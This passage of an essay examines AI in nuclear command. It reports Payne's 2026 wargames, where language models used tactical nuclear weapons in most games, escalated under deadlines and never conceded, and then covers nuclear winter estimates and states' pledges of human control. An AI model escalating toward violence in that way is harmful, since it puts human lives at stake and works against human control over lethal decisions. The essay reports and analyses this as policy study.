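In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games against each other. On each turn, a model chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports "nuclear signalling" in 95 per cent of games, though elsewhere it describes that figure as actual strikes. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, and GPT-5.2 used them in 79 per cent. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war, while GPT-5.2 reached one in 14 per cent of its games.

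No model ever chose to surrender or make concessions. Threats rarely worked either, since the other model usually escalated in return, which means that k, in the terms used above, was high. Deadlines also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games, but it often climbed to the highest levels of escalation when it had to win by a certain turn. That is worrying for anyone whose reason for using AI is that there is so little time to respond.

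Each model played only 14 games, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two games. The simulation also included random accidents that changed a model's chosen move, and only that model knew it was a mistake. This is a sensible way to test how rivals handle a false trigger, but *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents could only make a move more aggressive and happened only after a game had reached the nuclear level. By its count, accidents led to all-out war twice as often as the models' own decisions did, so GPT-5.2 may not have chosen either of its two.

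The models also faced no real losses, and because they played only each other, the study can't show that people in their place would have behaved better. An earlier experiment, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used a different design and had milder results. Most of its models escalated even when the scenario began with no conflict, but they used nuclear weapons only in rare cases. Such large differences between studies suggest that the models' behaviour depends heavily on the scenario and the options they see. That dependence is itself a problem for an automatic weapon, because its designers can't know what scenario it will face.

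No government is known to have given a language model control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), but he was talking about analysing large amounts of data, so both statements may be true. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, compared China, India and the United States, and had to rely partly on technical journals and press reports because official policy was so unclear.

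### The machine nobody meant to build

Daniel Ellsberg thought that the existing nuclear arsenals were already a doomsday machine. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls seeing, in 1961, the American military's own estimate that its war plan would kill about 600 million people, many of them in allied and neutral countries downwind. The planners had not included the effects of smoke from the fires.

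In 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued that a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter". The heat of the fires and then of the Sun would lift soot from burning cities into the stratosphere. Rain could not wash it out at that height, so it would block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. Ellsberg concluded that the United States and Russia each had a doomsday machine, although neither had set out to build one.

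The most detailed estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They modelled an American–Russian war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and calculated that more than five billion people could starve within two years. For a war that put 16 million tonnes there, the figure was over 900 million.

Critics dispute the estimates of soot more than the estimates of crop losses. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found a milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the smoke stayed too low to cause the cooling that Sagan had feared, though oil wells in a desert are a poor model of a burning city. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated an exchange between India and Pakistan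 and found that too little soot rose high enough to affect the climate much. Alan Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a thinly built suburb, which has far less to burn than a South Asian city centre.

The estimate is a product of several uncertain quantities, so small disagreements about each one can change the result a lot. If half as many fires start, each produces half as much soot, and half as large a share of that soot reaches the stratosphere, the total falls to an eighth, from 150 million tonnes to about 19 million. On Xia's figures, that would still starve around a billion people, which would be the worst disaster in history but wouldn't kill most of humanity.

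The nuclear system that Ellsberg called a doomsday machine would cause destruction on that scale only if the more pessimistic climate models are roughly right. It isn't automatic, since people still have to launch the missiles. He argued that delegating launch authority brought it closer to being automatic, because killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation and more people could start a war by mistake. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch or remove the soot once it reaches the stratosphere.

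Nuclear winter is an unusual deterrent. If the models are right, a large enough first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the victim never fired back. This would happen automatically, and nobody could stop it. But it deters only an attacker who believes the models, and a leader who has read the Los Alamos paper might not.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

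| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human "in the loop" in all cases, both in informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and in carrying them out |
| Russia (2026) | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| China (2025) | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| Britain (2022) | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
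| France (2022, with the US and Britain) | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

China and the United States also jointly affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reports that in October 2026 an Indian delegate told a UN committee the decision "should be taken by humans", which is a little weaker than India's earlier "will".

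Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon with a human "in the loop" needs a person to select and authorise each target. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can attack without approval, but a person can step in to stop it. But the nuclear-armed countries haven't agreed on any definitions, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because the phrase has no clear meaning in law.

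These pledges are vague enough that Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would satisfy most of them, since an officer decides whether to launch. A government with a fully automatic machine might even claim that its leader made the human decision when he switched it on. The American wording is harder to evade because it covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it, and a president can't take part in a decision to end nuclear use if no one can stop the weapons.

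On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems, and urged nuclear-armed countries to publish policies saying that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. No nuclear-armed country voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

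The resolution that these governments rejected asks for more than they had already promised. It covers the whole system of command, control and communications as well as the decision to fire, and it asks governments to explain how they keep their promise. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

US law goes slightly further. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A Senate panel has since approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

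Treaties have fared worse. New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding.

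Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty against automatic nuclear launch, which each member would also write into its own law. They suggest that countries could threaten sanctions against anyone caught building such a system, but admit that checking compliance might be impossible. Inspectors would have as much trouble finding a hidden launch program as an enemy has finding a hidden override. Kimball suggests that the major nuclear-armed countries start by formally committing to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants regular reports on how each country uses AI in its nuclear forces, independent audits, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That last change doesn't require inspecting software. If leaders have hours to respond instead of minutes, they have much less reason to hand the decision to a computer.
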